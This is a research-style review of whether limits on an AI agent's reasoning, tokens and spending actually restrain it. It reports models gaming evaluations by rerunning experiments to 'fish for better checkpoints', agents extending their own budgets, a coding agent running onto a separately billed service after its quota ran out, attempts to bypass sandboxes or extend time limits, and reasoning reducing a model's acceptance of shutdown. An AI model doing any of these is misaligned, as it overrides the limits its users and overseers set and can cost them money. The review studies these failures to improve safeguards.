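On identical questions, adding reasoning made Sonnet 4 less willing to accept being switched off and o3 slightly more willing. It raised the reward-hacking signal in some models trained partly on reward hacking, but not in versions of the same models without that training. When developers had already trained a model to refuse harmful requests, more reasoning usually helped it recognise those requests. These results suggest that the effect of more reasoning depends on what training has led the model to pursue. The evidence is thin, because only Wilhelm and colleagues varied the training while keeping the underlying model the same, and they measured activations rather than behaviour. The effect also depends on the task, since reasoning helps more when the rule is clear and the harm is hard to see.

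This makes a cap on reasoning a poor general safeguard. A cap would be most useful for a model that tends to exploit its objective, and most harmful for one that relies on reasoning to notice danger. A single model could do both in different situations. Gema and colleagues recommend testing models across the full range of reasoning lengths, since a model that seems safe with short reasoning may behave differently with long reasoning. The results of Fu and colleagues are a reason to also test models that seem safe with long reasoning at shorter lengths, because a developer who lowers the effort setting to save money may also be removing a safeguard.

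Most of these tests involve a single answer, and many of the harms are mild or hypothetical. The models state a preference, pick an option in an invented dilemma or get a sum wrong. The fragmented requests are for seriously harmful information, but a person would still have to act on it. Even the boat track lasts only 50 steps. None of the experiments tests an agent on a long task where an extensive search could find a damaging plan that a brief one would miss, although a limit should help most in that situation.

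The tests are also too small to find rare harms reliably. Fu and colleagues used 300 responses for each effort level in their analysis of failures. If longer reasoning raised the chance of a catastrophic plan from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a sample of 300 responses would still contain no such plan about 74% of the time.

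## What a limit restrains once planning has been learned

A limit on deliberation should matter most on long tasks, where an agent may have to work for hours before it can do serious damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that agents do much worse on such tasks when their budget is small. But each generation of models can do more within the same budget. One reason is that training can move planning out of the program that runs a model and into the model itself, where it doesn't count against the budget.

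### How much a budget holds back

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports tests in which agents attempted hacking tasks with token budgets that reached 50 million or more. The main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimated horizon on narrow cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grew sevenfold as the budget grew twentyfold, so each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by a little more than half on average.

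Agents completed some tasks only above a certain token budget. The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. These tests measure ability rather than willingness to do harm, but the ability to carry out such an attack is itself dangerous. A cap of 20 million tokens would have stopped every tested agent before it finished. This is direct evidence that a cap can make an agent less dangerous.

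AISI also found that tasks that take a person longer require more tokens. A minute's work needs thousands, an hour's needs millions, and a week's needs billions. A cap on tokens therefore roughly limits the length of the jobs an agent can do. It does not prevent quick harmful actions, such as deleting a directory.

Cost alone won't keep token budgets small. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in earlier tests with the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. If tokens become cheaper, a fixed dollar cap will also allow more of them.

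How much a cap restrains an agent depends on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared budgets on seven sets of tasks. On difficult medical questions, all six models tested stopped improving within about 16,000 tokens, so a cap above that level would not have lowered their scores. On a software repair test, raising the budget from 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. On 12 research-level mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. If so, hacking is among the abilities that a cap restrains most.

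### The same budget for a newer model

AISI had earlier estimated that, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens, the horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 2 hours to 14 in 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months. If the trend continues, a model released then could do with 2.5 million tokens what today's best models do with 50 million. A developer who never changed the cap would have lost the whole benefit of setting it at 2.5 million tokens instead of 50 million.

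Newer models also gain more from a large budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon grew about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A cap therefore holds back more ability in newer models, even though they can also do more under it. Tests run under the cap don't measure how much more an agent could do if someone removed it, which is one reason to test models above their normal budget. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card does something similar by reporting performance at several levels of reasoning effort.

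McFadyen and colleagues compared newer and older models task by task on six of their seven task sets. The newer models solved more tasks on all six. On five, they also succeeded more consistently on tasks they were able to solve. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four, with no clear change on the mathematics problems or on a set of expert-level academic questions. So most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and failing less often, and only some from needing less computation. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

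Restricting a newer model to a single attempt restrains it little if that attempt can be long. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting the budget helped newer models less than older ones on all five sets of tasks where they made this comparison. On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Most of the theory about capped search concerns n, the number of candidates, but the length of each attempt may be the more important limit for these agents.

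### Exchanging search for training

Board games show most clearly how training can replace deliberation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents used AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search explores what could follow from those moves before the agent plays one.

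Jones then varied how many positions the search could examine, from 1 to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This held down to a search of one position, where the agent doesn't look ahead at all. At that rate, an agent that searched 64 positions could play as well by searching about four after ten times as much training, and without looking ahead after about 34 times as much.

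Language models allow a similar trade between training and test-time compute (the computation a trained model uses while working on a task), though at a different rate. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to reach the same performance. Conversely, ten times as much training compute could make up for a 25-fold cut in test-time compute. The trade has limits, since the best performance still requires both kinds of compute, and larger models make better use of each token on harder tasks.

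Jones also noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time. The win rate is the same if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with 20 draws against 10 has a 20/30 chance of holding the highest number. Training thus had the same effect as best-of-n sampling done before the game. Jones warns that this may be a coincidence, but it illustrates how an agent can benefit from a long search done in training while searching only briefly during play.

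### Chess without looking ahead

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search a network can learn by copying its results. They took positions from 10 million online chess games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time, evaluate every legal move in each position. At 50 milliseconds per move, evaluating 15.3 billion moves took about 8,864 days of computation. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. The network plays by estimating the value of each legal move once and picking the highest, with no separate program to search the moves that could follow.

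This network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain the result, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. However, the network was weaker than the program it had learned from. The ratings in the table come from a tournament among chess programs and can't be compared with the rating against people.

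| Program | Evaluates each move once | Searches ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and Stockfish, its teacher | 2299 | 2711 |

In each row, search adds between 410 and 480 points, enough for the version with search to score more than 90% against the version without it. A ban on search would therefore weaken all three considerably. But Leela without search is almost as strong as AlphaZero with it, so a better-trained network can recover most of the strength lost to a ban.

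The network also learns the objective behind the evaluations it copies. If Stockfish had greatly overvalued queens, the network would have learned to overvalue them too and would have made the resulting mistakes without any search. Removing search from an agent with a flawed objective doesn't remove what the agent learned from earlier searches guided by that objective.

### Plans inside a network

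A network with no search program may still learn to plan internally. Researchers have looked for this in DRC, an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. DRC learns by trial and error, and its designers gave it neither a search procedure nor a model of how the game works.

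In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers called probes to read the agent's plans from its activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted which way a box would next leave it. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked.

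To test whether these plans controlled the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues altered them. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the pattern for "never enter" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they changed the last layer of the network, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar strength. They succeeded in changing a box's route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% with random patterns.

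These plans can reach far ahead. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted the agent's box movements 50 steps in advance with at least 90% accuracy. They found no sign that the network scores whole plans and picks the best, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this way. It may instead improve a single plan using rules of thumb. A limit on the number of plans an agent compares would have no clear meaning for a network that works this way.

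In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them store planned paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Particular weights extend a path one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last steps so that another path can form. After the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the agent solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

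Designers might be able to shorten an agent's plans by weakening such weights, which would limit the planning itself instead of the time available for it. But this network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and its grid of numbers matches the puzzle's grid. Language models are vastly larger, and their numbers don't match the layout of a problem in this way.

Chess networks also look ahead. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's network without its tree search. They replaced the network's activations on a puzzle with those from a slightly altered version, one square at a time. Replacing the activations on the square where a piece would land on the third move, counting both players' moves, had an unusually large effect, equivalent to cutting the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. *Understanding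 the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the finding to the fifth and seventh moves and reports that the network can consider several lines of play. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, so the network may not be able to look much further.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network seems to solve partway through its calculation before settling on a different move. The network still looks ahead in these puzzles, but learned preferences for certain kinds of move override the look-ahead. Finding a planning mechanism inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

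Language models can plan within a single step of writing too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model activated representations of words that could end it, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It made these plans without writing any reasoning, so a cap on reasoning tokens would not have prevented them. But the plans covered only one line, and they don't show that a model could plan a 20-hour attack without writing out its reasoning.

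### Walking in circles to think

The Sokoban network can do only a fixed amount of computation per move, because its three layers each run three times before it acts. It also loses 0.1 points for every move. It still learned to plan for longer. Taufeeque and colleagues report in the 2024 paper that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five moves of a level, and continues to improve its plan as it walks.

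Several tests suggest that the circles are not mistakes. The plan's accuracy, on a 100-point scale, rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and by 0.60 points at comparable moments outside them. When the researchers made the agent wait six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still at a smaller penalty than moving. It then stood still more often, but the total steps spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

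A circle of four moves loses 0.4 points and finishing a level earns a bonus of 10, so the circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about 4 percentage points. The agent stayed within the limit on computation per move but got more computation by making more moves, so a limit on thinking per action needs a limit on the number of actions as well.

Other networks explicitly decide when to stop. Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time (2016) has a network produce a number between 0 and 1 after each internal step and stop once the total reaches about 1. If the numbers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, it stops after three steps. Training penalizes each step, so the network learns to stop when more steps would improve its answers too little to outweigh the penalty. Results depend heavily on the size of the penalty, which designers have to set by trial and error.

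PonderNet, which Banino, Balaguer and Blundell introduced in 2021, treats the number the network produces at each step as the probability of stopping there. A network that always produces 0.25 would take four steps on average. Training penalises the network for departing from a pattern of stopping times that the designers choose, rather than penalising every step equally. In one test, the network had to determine whether a list contained an odd number of ones. On lists harder than any in its training, it used nearly twice as many steps as usual and remained almost perfectly accurate.

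An agent that learns when to stop planning can vary how long it plans, which makes it more useful. But the average number of steps it takes in training doesn't limit how many it takes in an unfamiliar situation. Any flaw in the score used in training also carries over to the learned stopping rule.

### Would a speed penalty prevent internal search?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) ask when training will produce a network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and their main worry is that its internal objective may differ from the one its developers used in training. They suggest that penalising computation during training might make such networks less likely, because search has to work out an answer each time the network needs one, whereas a rule of thumb learned in training can give the answer almost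 immediately.

The chess results support part of this argument, since Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play very well without explicitly exploring future positions. But they didn't examine whether it had learned to look ahead internally, as Leela's network had. Search also still gave an advantage of about 400 points, so a speed penalty would have to outweigh that advantage to remove the incentive to search.

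In many networks, a penalty on running time would not affect internal search. Leela's network does the same number of calculations for every position, whether it uses them to look ahead or to recognise familiar patterns, so it would save no time by giving up look-ahead. A penalty can make a difference only if the network can stop early, as PonderNet can, or if developers use the penalty to choose a smaller network. The Sokoban agent was penalised for every move and still learned to walk in circles, because the better plans that resulted earned more reward than the extra moves lost.

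A network that relies on rules of thumb can also pursue the wrong objective. Preventing search would make it less likely to invent a new exploit in a situation that training never covered, but the network could still repeat any exploit that training had rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues' proposal is therefore better suited to preventing new harmful plans than to correcting a wrong objective.

### Search, train and search again

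AlphaZero improves by repeating a cycle. Tree search makes the agent play better than its network could alone, and training on those games improves the network, which the next search then uses. Jones kept each search at 64 positions throughout training, yet the agents progressed from random to perfect play on boards of up to 9 × 9. The network learned from a growing total amount of deliberation even though the limit on each search stayed the same.

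The same cycle can defeat a cap on best-of-n sampling. In the earlier example, where one response in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model, a cap of 10 keeps exploits to about 1% of the chosen responses. Suppose developers then train the model until a single response scores as well on the proxy as the best of 10 used to. If the model copies the selected responses perfectly, about 1% of its ordinary responses are exploits, and the best of 10 is an exploit 9.5% of the time. Another round of training raises that to 63%.

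Each search in this example considers at most 10 candidates, but three rounds of selection have the same effect as choosing the best of 1,000 responses from the original model. In general, r rounds of best-of-n with perfect copying are equivalent to a single search over n^r candidates. In each round, the risk of a capped search is still at most n times p, but only if p is measured on the current model. A developer who measured p only once, before the first round, would still calculate a risk of 1% in the third round.

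Real cycles differ from this example, and the risk could be lower or higher. Copying is imperfect, as the gap between Ruoss and colleagues' network and Stockfish shows, so exploits might spread more slowly. But training can also teach a model a general habit of exploiting its score, which it may then apply in new ways. The scorer matters most. If it always ranked exploits last, the same cycle would make them extremely rare. AlphaZero's cycle works well because it is always clear who won a game of Hex.

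Many methods for training language models follow this pattern. De Sabbata and colleagues, for example, repeatedly trained a model on its own higher-scoring chains of reasoning, but they could score those chains against known correct answers. For tasks without known answers, developers could check the selected responses with a better scorer before training on them, and measure p again after each round. Measuring p is demanding because showing that it is tiny takes a very large number of clean plans each round. Short-horizon training of the kind Farquhar and colleagues tested acts earlier, by removing the reward for learning multi-step exploits.

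The cycle also complicates regulation based on compute. MIRI identifies two ways test-time compute could weaken rules that apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. Developers could improve a finished model by letting it think for longer, or they could have it generate high-quality data to train a better one. In the second case, the computation that produced the data might not count as training. If a rule limits only test-time compute, developers can compensate with more training.

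### When models run the training

So far people have designed most of these cycles, but models are beginning to take part. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method. Each agent was asked to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access. The test used a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, as the comparison. Neither of the two main models had seen this technique.

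GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its method made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for that, the figure was 15%, and the improvement seems to have come from methods the model already knew. Claude Fable 5's method produced no real improvement. Two newer models did not match the human method either, though they had probably seen it in training. At these budgets, the agents could not find a new training method comparable to the human one.

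Both models got better scores by repeating nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Both were deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. A smaller budget would have allowed fewer repeats, but it would also have left less computation for real experiments. Testing the chosen method again in a fresh run would remove the false gain without restricting the search.

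Models have done better on at least one narrower research task. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one GPU. According to its title, Anthropic's Fable performs best at both this task and specification gaming, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is specified. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure.

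A model can use existing training methods to move planning into another model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol carried out Luna's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, from a fairly vague instruction. A cap on how long Sol may think about each step of such a job does not determine how much Luna can plan afterward.

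## Whether agents keep to the limits they are given

AISI's tests show that a token cap can hold an agent back when the testing software enforces it. In everyday use, many limits depend partly on the agent noticing them, planning within them and stopping. Recent tests suggest that agents do this poorly. Users have also reported enforced limits that left out much of what an agent did.

### A counter that agents ignored

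Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes 2026 tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 repaired software with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. Ramp sells spending-control tools to companies, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that something outside the agent should control the agent's spending.

The researchers first added a running counter to the agent's prompt, with a warning that going over the budget would end the run and fail the task. In more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget. Success rates, average spending and the number of turns stayed about the same, so the agents weren't cutting back without mentioning it. Lowering the agent's grade for every token it used had no visible effect either. The researchers then gave the agent a tool for requesting more budget, which it never used in over 5,000 turns.

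Next, Ramp paused each run at the limit and made the agent choose whether to continue. The agent extended its own budget 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. One extension let the run continue to the end, so even with neutral wording the budget stopped only about one in five of the runs that reached it. Ramp notes that the agent was judging its own work, and that stopping meant failing a task it had been told to finish.

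Ramp then gave the decision to a separate model, the controller. The controller received the task and a snapshot of the work, including the files changed and the tests run, but not the agent's assessment of its own progress. It scored 1 for extending a run that went on to succeed, 0 for extending one that failed, and 1/2 for refusing. The best policy is therefore to extend a run if its chance of success is above 1/2. The run would have succeeded in 50 of the 100 test cases, so a controller that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

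The six controller models were right in 49% to 67% of cases. Ramp writes that four of them approved almost everything, but its figures imply that they approved only 53% to 59% of cases. The models' main problem was that they could hardly tell promising runs from hopeless ones. When the researchers told them the true odds for each task, all six were right every time. This shows that the models can compare a probability with 1/2, but the true odds nearly determine the answer, and a controller in real use wouldn't have them.

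The controllers were also easy to influence. After one sentence of misleading advice from "a colleague", their accuracy fell to between 6% and 52%, while with correct advice it was between 64% and 100%. A controller that read the agent's account of its progress might defer to that too, and using it would then be little better than letting the agent decide.

### Can agents predict what they will need?

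Ramp's agents may have ignored the budget because they did not know how much they would need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately tested whether models can estimate this. They recorded five models working on tasks, then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to estimate, as a range, how much more it would need to finish, or declare the task impossible. The tasks were Sokoban puzzles, software repairs, questions that required searching for information, and managing a warehouse, where the budget covered money, time and storage space.

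On every kind of task, every model underestimated what it would need more often than it overestimated. The best predicted ranges, Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the warehouse task, contained the true figure only about half the time. Models that were better at a task weren't reliably better at predicting what it would take. On software repairs, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72% of the tasks, but its ranges contained the true figure 30% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 58%, and its ranges were right 44% of the time.

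The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and usually gave no warning until the last fifth. Ending a run when the model declared the task impossible still saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

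Training can improve some of this ability. Training on examples raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. The ranges it gave improved less. Even after further training with reinforcement learning, they contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

These errors matter for any agent that decides for itself when to stop. If it overestimates its chance of success and underestimates what it will need, it will continue in cases where the same stopping rule, with accurate forecasts, would have led it to stop. Sun and colleagues found a related weakness in the models they tested, which chose effort levels no better than chance.

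### Work that continued after a quota ran out

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an agent's work continuing after its usage quota ran out. The user had given a large image and video analysis job to ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a subscription with a usage quota. One session used up the quota, and its work continued on a service that OpenAI bills separately. According to the user, that service handled 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens in a single day, for about $453. The work also used another company's paid service.

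The quota covered only the subscription. The user had also set a $600 monthly spending limit for the organisation, which one might expect to cover the separate service, but the July bill came to $812.47. The user concluded that this limit had worked as a notification, not a cap. The user found the extra requests on the billing page, but the agent's own log did not record them.

The user instructed the agent to keep working until the job was complete. The user ruled out the ChatGPT website but didn't mention paid services, because it hadn't occurred to them that the agent would use one. A forum reply describes the problem as treating access to a paid service as permission to spend money on it. The user has since added an instruction to save progress and stop when the agent reaches a limit.

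This resembles the objection that a limited agent could hand its thinking to something without a limit. Here the agent only had to continue an ordinary job by another available route, without needing a plan to free itself from a restriction.

### A catalogue of overruns

Other overruns have more ordinary causes. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) searched the public issue trackers of 21 frameworks (software libraries and tools for building and running agents) and confirmed 63 budget overruns between 2023 and 2026. Another 47 entries are mostly requests for a missing budget feature or developers' admissions that their framework lacks one.

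The most common cause, found in 27 of the 110 entries, was an agent repeatedly retrying something that failed. Another 22 involved costs that the software reported wrongly or not at all. In 13, the text the agent sent to the model kept growing. Two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately, so these counts are rough.

An agent can use up its budget surprisingly quickly if it sends the whole conversation to the model every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model has processed 55,000 tokens after 10 turns and about 5 million after 100, although the conversation itself is then only 100,000 tokens long. A cap on turns that looks safe can therefore allow far more computation than its designer expected.

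The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150, and one user of Anthropic's Claude Code lost $235 in four days. Khan notes that developers often fixed these faults within a day or two of a report, but only after at least one user had lost money. Because the losses were financial, the catalogue provides evidence about whether limits hold but doesn't show whether holding them prevents more serious harm.

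*Amazon dépense par erreur 1,8 M$ en utilisant une IA Claude* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million, 860% over budget, running Claude Sonnet on a project it never delivered. TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026) adds that the company took five months to notice. The budget was for the project, and people were supposed to monitor it. Neither report suggests that an agent evaded a limit.

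### What a limit counts

Software can enforce a limit exactly and still miss some of the computation. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for its testing software Inspect, is unusually clear about this. Inspect offers a "working limit", which counts the time an agent spends working and leaves out the time it spends waiting, for example for a person to approve an action. This is fairer to an agent that has to wait for a busy server. But while the agent waits, Inspect doesn't count background processes, commands that a sandboxed agent runs on its own, or work inside some agent libraries. (A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running an agent's code.)

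Suppose an agent with a working limit of 10 minutes works for 8 minutes, starts a long calculation in the background, and then waits 20 minutes for someone to approve its next step. Inspect counts only the first 8 minutes, even though the calculation keeps running during the wait. UK AISI warns that a run can last much longer than its working limit, and advises developers always to set a limit on clock time as well. Its example pairs a working limit of 10 minutes with a clock limit of 30 minutes.

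An agent can also exceed a limit because of when the software checks it. Inspect checks token limits when the agent calls a model, so a single long response can take a run past its limit. An agent that has used 499,000 of its 500,000 tokens and then makes a call that uses 60,000 will finish about 12% over. Developers can reduce this by also limiting the length of each response. Khan found the same weakness in two common tools that track spending in dollars, which check the total only after a call has finished. Dahal and colleagues' meta-reasoning agent went slightly over its allowance for a similar reason.

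Timing budget checks is harder when an agent delegates. Suppose $1 remains in a shared budget and ten subagents are each about to make a call that costs 50 cents. If they all check the budget before any of them has recorded its spending, each one finds enough money, and together they spend $5. Khan's catalogue has 11 entries involving delegation. When Khan reproduced the problem, a program that didn't coordinate the subagents' checks overspent in all 30 trials, while one that made each subagent wait its turn to check and update the budget never overspent.

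An agent can stay within a limit on its number of steps and still overspend. Several frameworks set such limits, and developers sometimes rely on them to control spending. In one of Khan's tests, agents under these limits spent up to 1,395% of a budget of about half a cent, because the limits did not account for the length of each response.

The most serious gap in a limit on deliberation may be that it doesn't fully cover the reasoning itself. Khan's tool reserves enough money for the longest response a call could produce, and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. This kept spending within the cap in all 160 runs of one test. But Khan warns that the guarantee doesn't extend to reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the cap on response length may not include. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's reasoning controls, though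 some of them, like Anthropic's effort setting, are only soft guidance.

### Warnings, self-management and hard caps

A warning tells a person that an agent has reached a set level of spending but leaves the agent running. It works if someone is available to act on it. The software developer Simon Willison argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026) that warnings aren't enough, because a program can spend hundreds or thousands of dollars by morning if the warning email arrives at midnight. He wants services that charge by usage to cut customers off at a set amount by default, and to let them remove the cap only if they accept responsibility for later charges.

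The main objection to spending caps is that businesses don't want their applications to stop working because of a budget. But Willison expects most would prefer errors to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000. Google Cloud introduced a cap for some services in July 2026. Amazon's cloud business announced one in September that pauses a project for the rest of the month, initially for a limited number of customers.

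An agent that manages its own limit can plan for its budget, finish what it has started and leave its work in a usable state. A hard cap may stop it halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another, which could be worse than finishing the job or never starting it. However, Ramp's agents ignored their budget, and the models that Lin and colleagues tested were poor at predicting how much they would need. For now, it seems safer to rely on self-management only to make good use of a budget, and to enforce a hard cap somewhat above it from outside.

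*Bounded Autonomy*, by Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), describes a stricter version of an external cap. All of an agent's calls to models and tools pass through one gateway, which counts tokens and enforces the budget. The agent can change its plan, but starting again doesn't reset its budget. They designed the system against attackers who try to make an agent waste resources, for example by feeding it endless error messages. Under a hard cap, such an attacker can stop the legitimate work by using up the budget, so the system keeps a small, fixed reserve for recovering from interruptions.

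The guarantee holds only if the agent can't get around the gateway. According to the Codex user, the agent could, because it had access to other paid services that the quota didn't cover. A hard cap on one service limits an agent's deliberation only if any other source of computation it can use is also capped.

A cap also works only if the agent cannot change it, and systems that rewrite their own code are a particular concern. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer*, used a language model to improve the program that directed it, and measured how often the model's code bypassed a sandbox. Chris Lu, Cong Lu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The AI Scientist* that their automated research system sometimes tried to extend its time limit instead of making its experiments faster. These early examples don't show how often current agents would do the same. A developer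 can avoid this problem by keeping the cap in a separate program that the agent has no permission to edit.

### Inattention, persistence and a preference for compute

Agents may exceed a limit because they pay no attention to it. The clearest evidence is Ramp's budget counter, since the agents neither mentioned the budget nor spent less. Ramp suggests that training gives models no reason to be frugal. Methods that train models to shorten their reasoning show that developers can change that. Meanwhile, an external cap is a good remedy, because an agent that ignores a limit has no reason to look for a way around it.

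An agent may also notice a limit and treat it as an obstacle to finishing its task. This would explain the Codex user's experience. Someone replying to the user's post compared it to coding agents trying a second way to connect to a website when the first fails, which users usually want. It would also explain why Ramp's agent usually extended its budget, since the only alternative was to fail. A cap can still stop a persistent agent, but only if it covers every route the agent could use. Developers can also make stopping an acceptable result, for example by giving the agent credit for clearly reporting unfinished work.

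An agent that valued compute for its own sake would seek more even when its task didn't require it. Neither the tests nor the incident reports provide good evidence of such a preference. Ramp's agents never used the tool for requesting more budget, and the rate at which they extended their budget fell by 18 percentage points after a change of wording, which would be surprising if they had this preference. Retry loops and counting errors can be explained without it.

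But nobody designed these tests to detect a preference for compute. A better test would offer an agent more computation after it had finished its task, or let it stop early without lowering its score. If it kept computing in either case, persistence on the task would be a less convincing explanation. Yudkowsky argues that more cognitive power is useful for nearly any goal, so even an agent without such a preference could have a reason to acquire compute.

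### How often does this happen?

Incident reports can show that something happens, but not how often. Khan's 63 overruns came from an unknown number of runs. The reported rate would be about one in 16,000 if there were a million runs, and about one in 16 million if there were a billion. The true rate would be higher in either case, because many users never notice a small loss or don't report it publicly. The catalogue also leaves out closed commercial products and reports in languages other than English.

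Khan chose frameworks partly because users had reported overruns in them, and claims only that the problem recurs. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects without selecting them for such reports, and found possible cases in 12. This suggests that the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't show how often overruns happen, because a project counts whether it had one overrun in a thousand runs or one in ten million. Entries in the main catalogue rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but Khan doesn't treat this as evidence that overruns are becoming more likely, since the number of agents and frameworks also grew.

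*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 21% of enterprises in a VentureBeat survey could not stop runaway spending in real time. The figure does not show how many companies have needed such a safeguard.

The record also lacks cases in which a limit worked. Khan found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid, but a user whose agent stops at its cap has little reason to report it. To estimate how often limits fail, developers would need to record every run that reaches a limit, including those that stop there, and check the agent's log against the bills for every service it could use.
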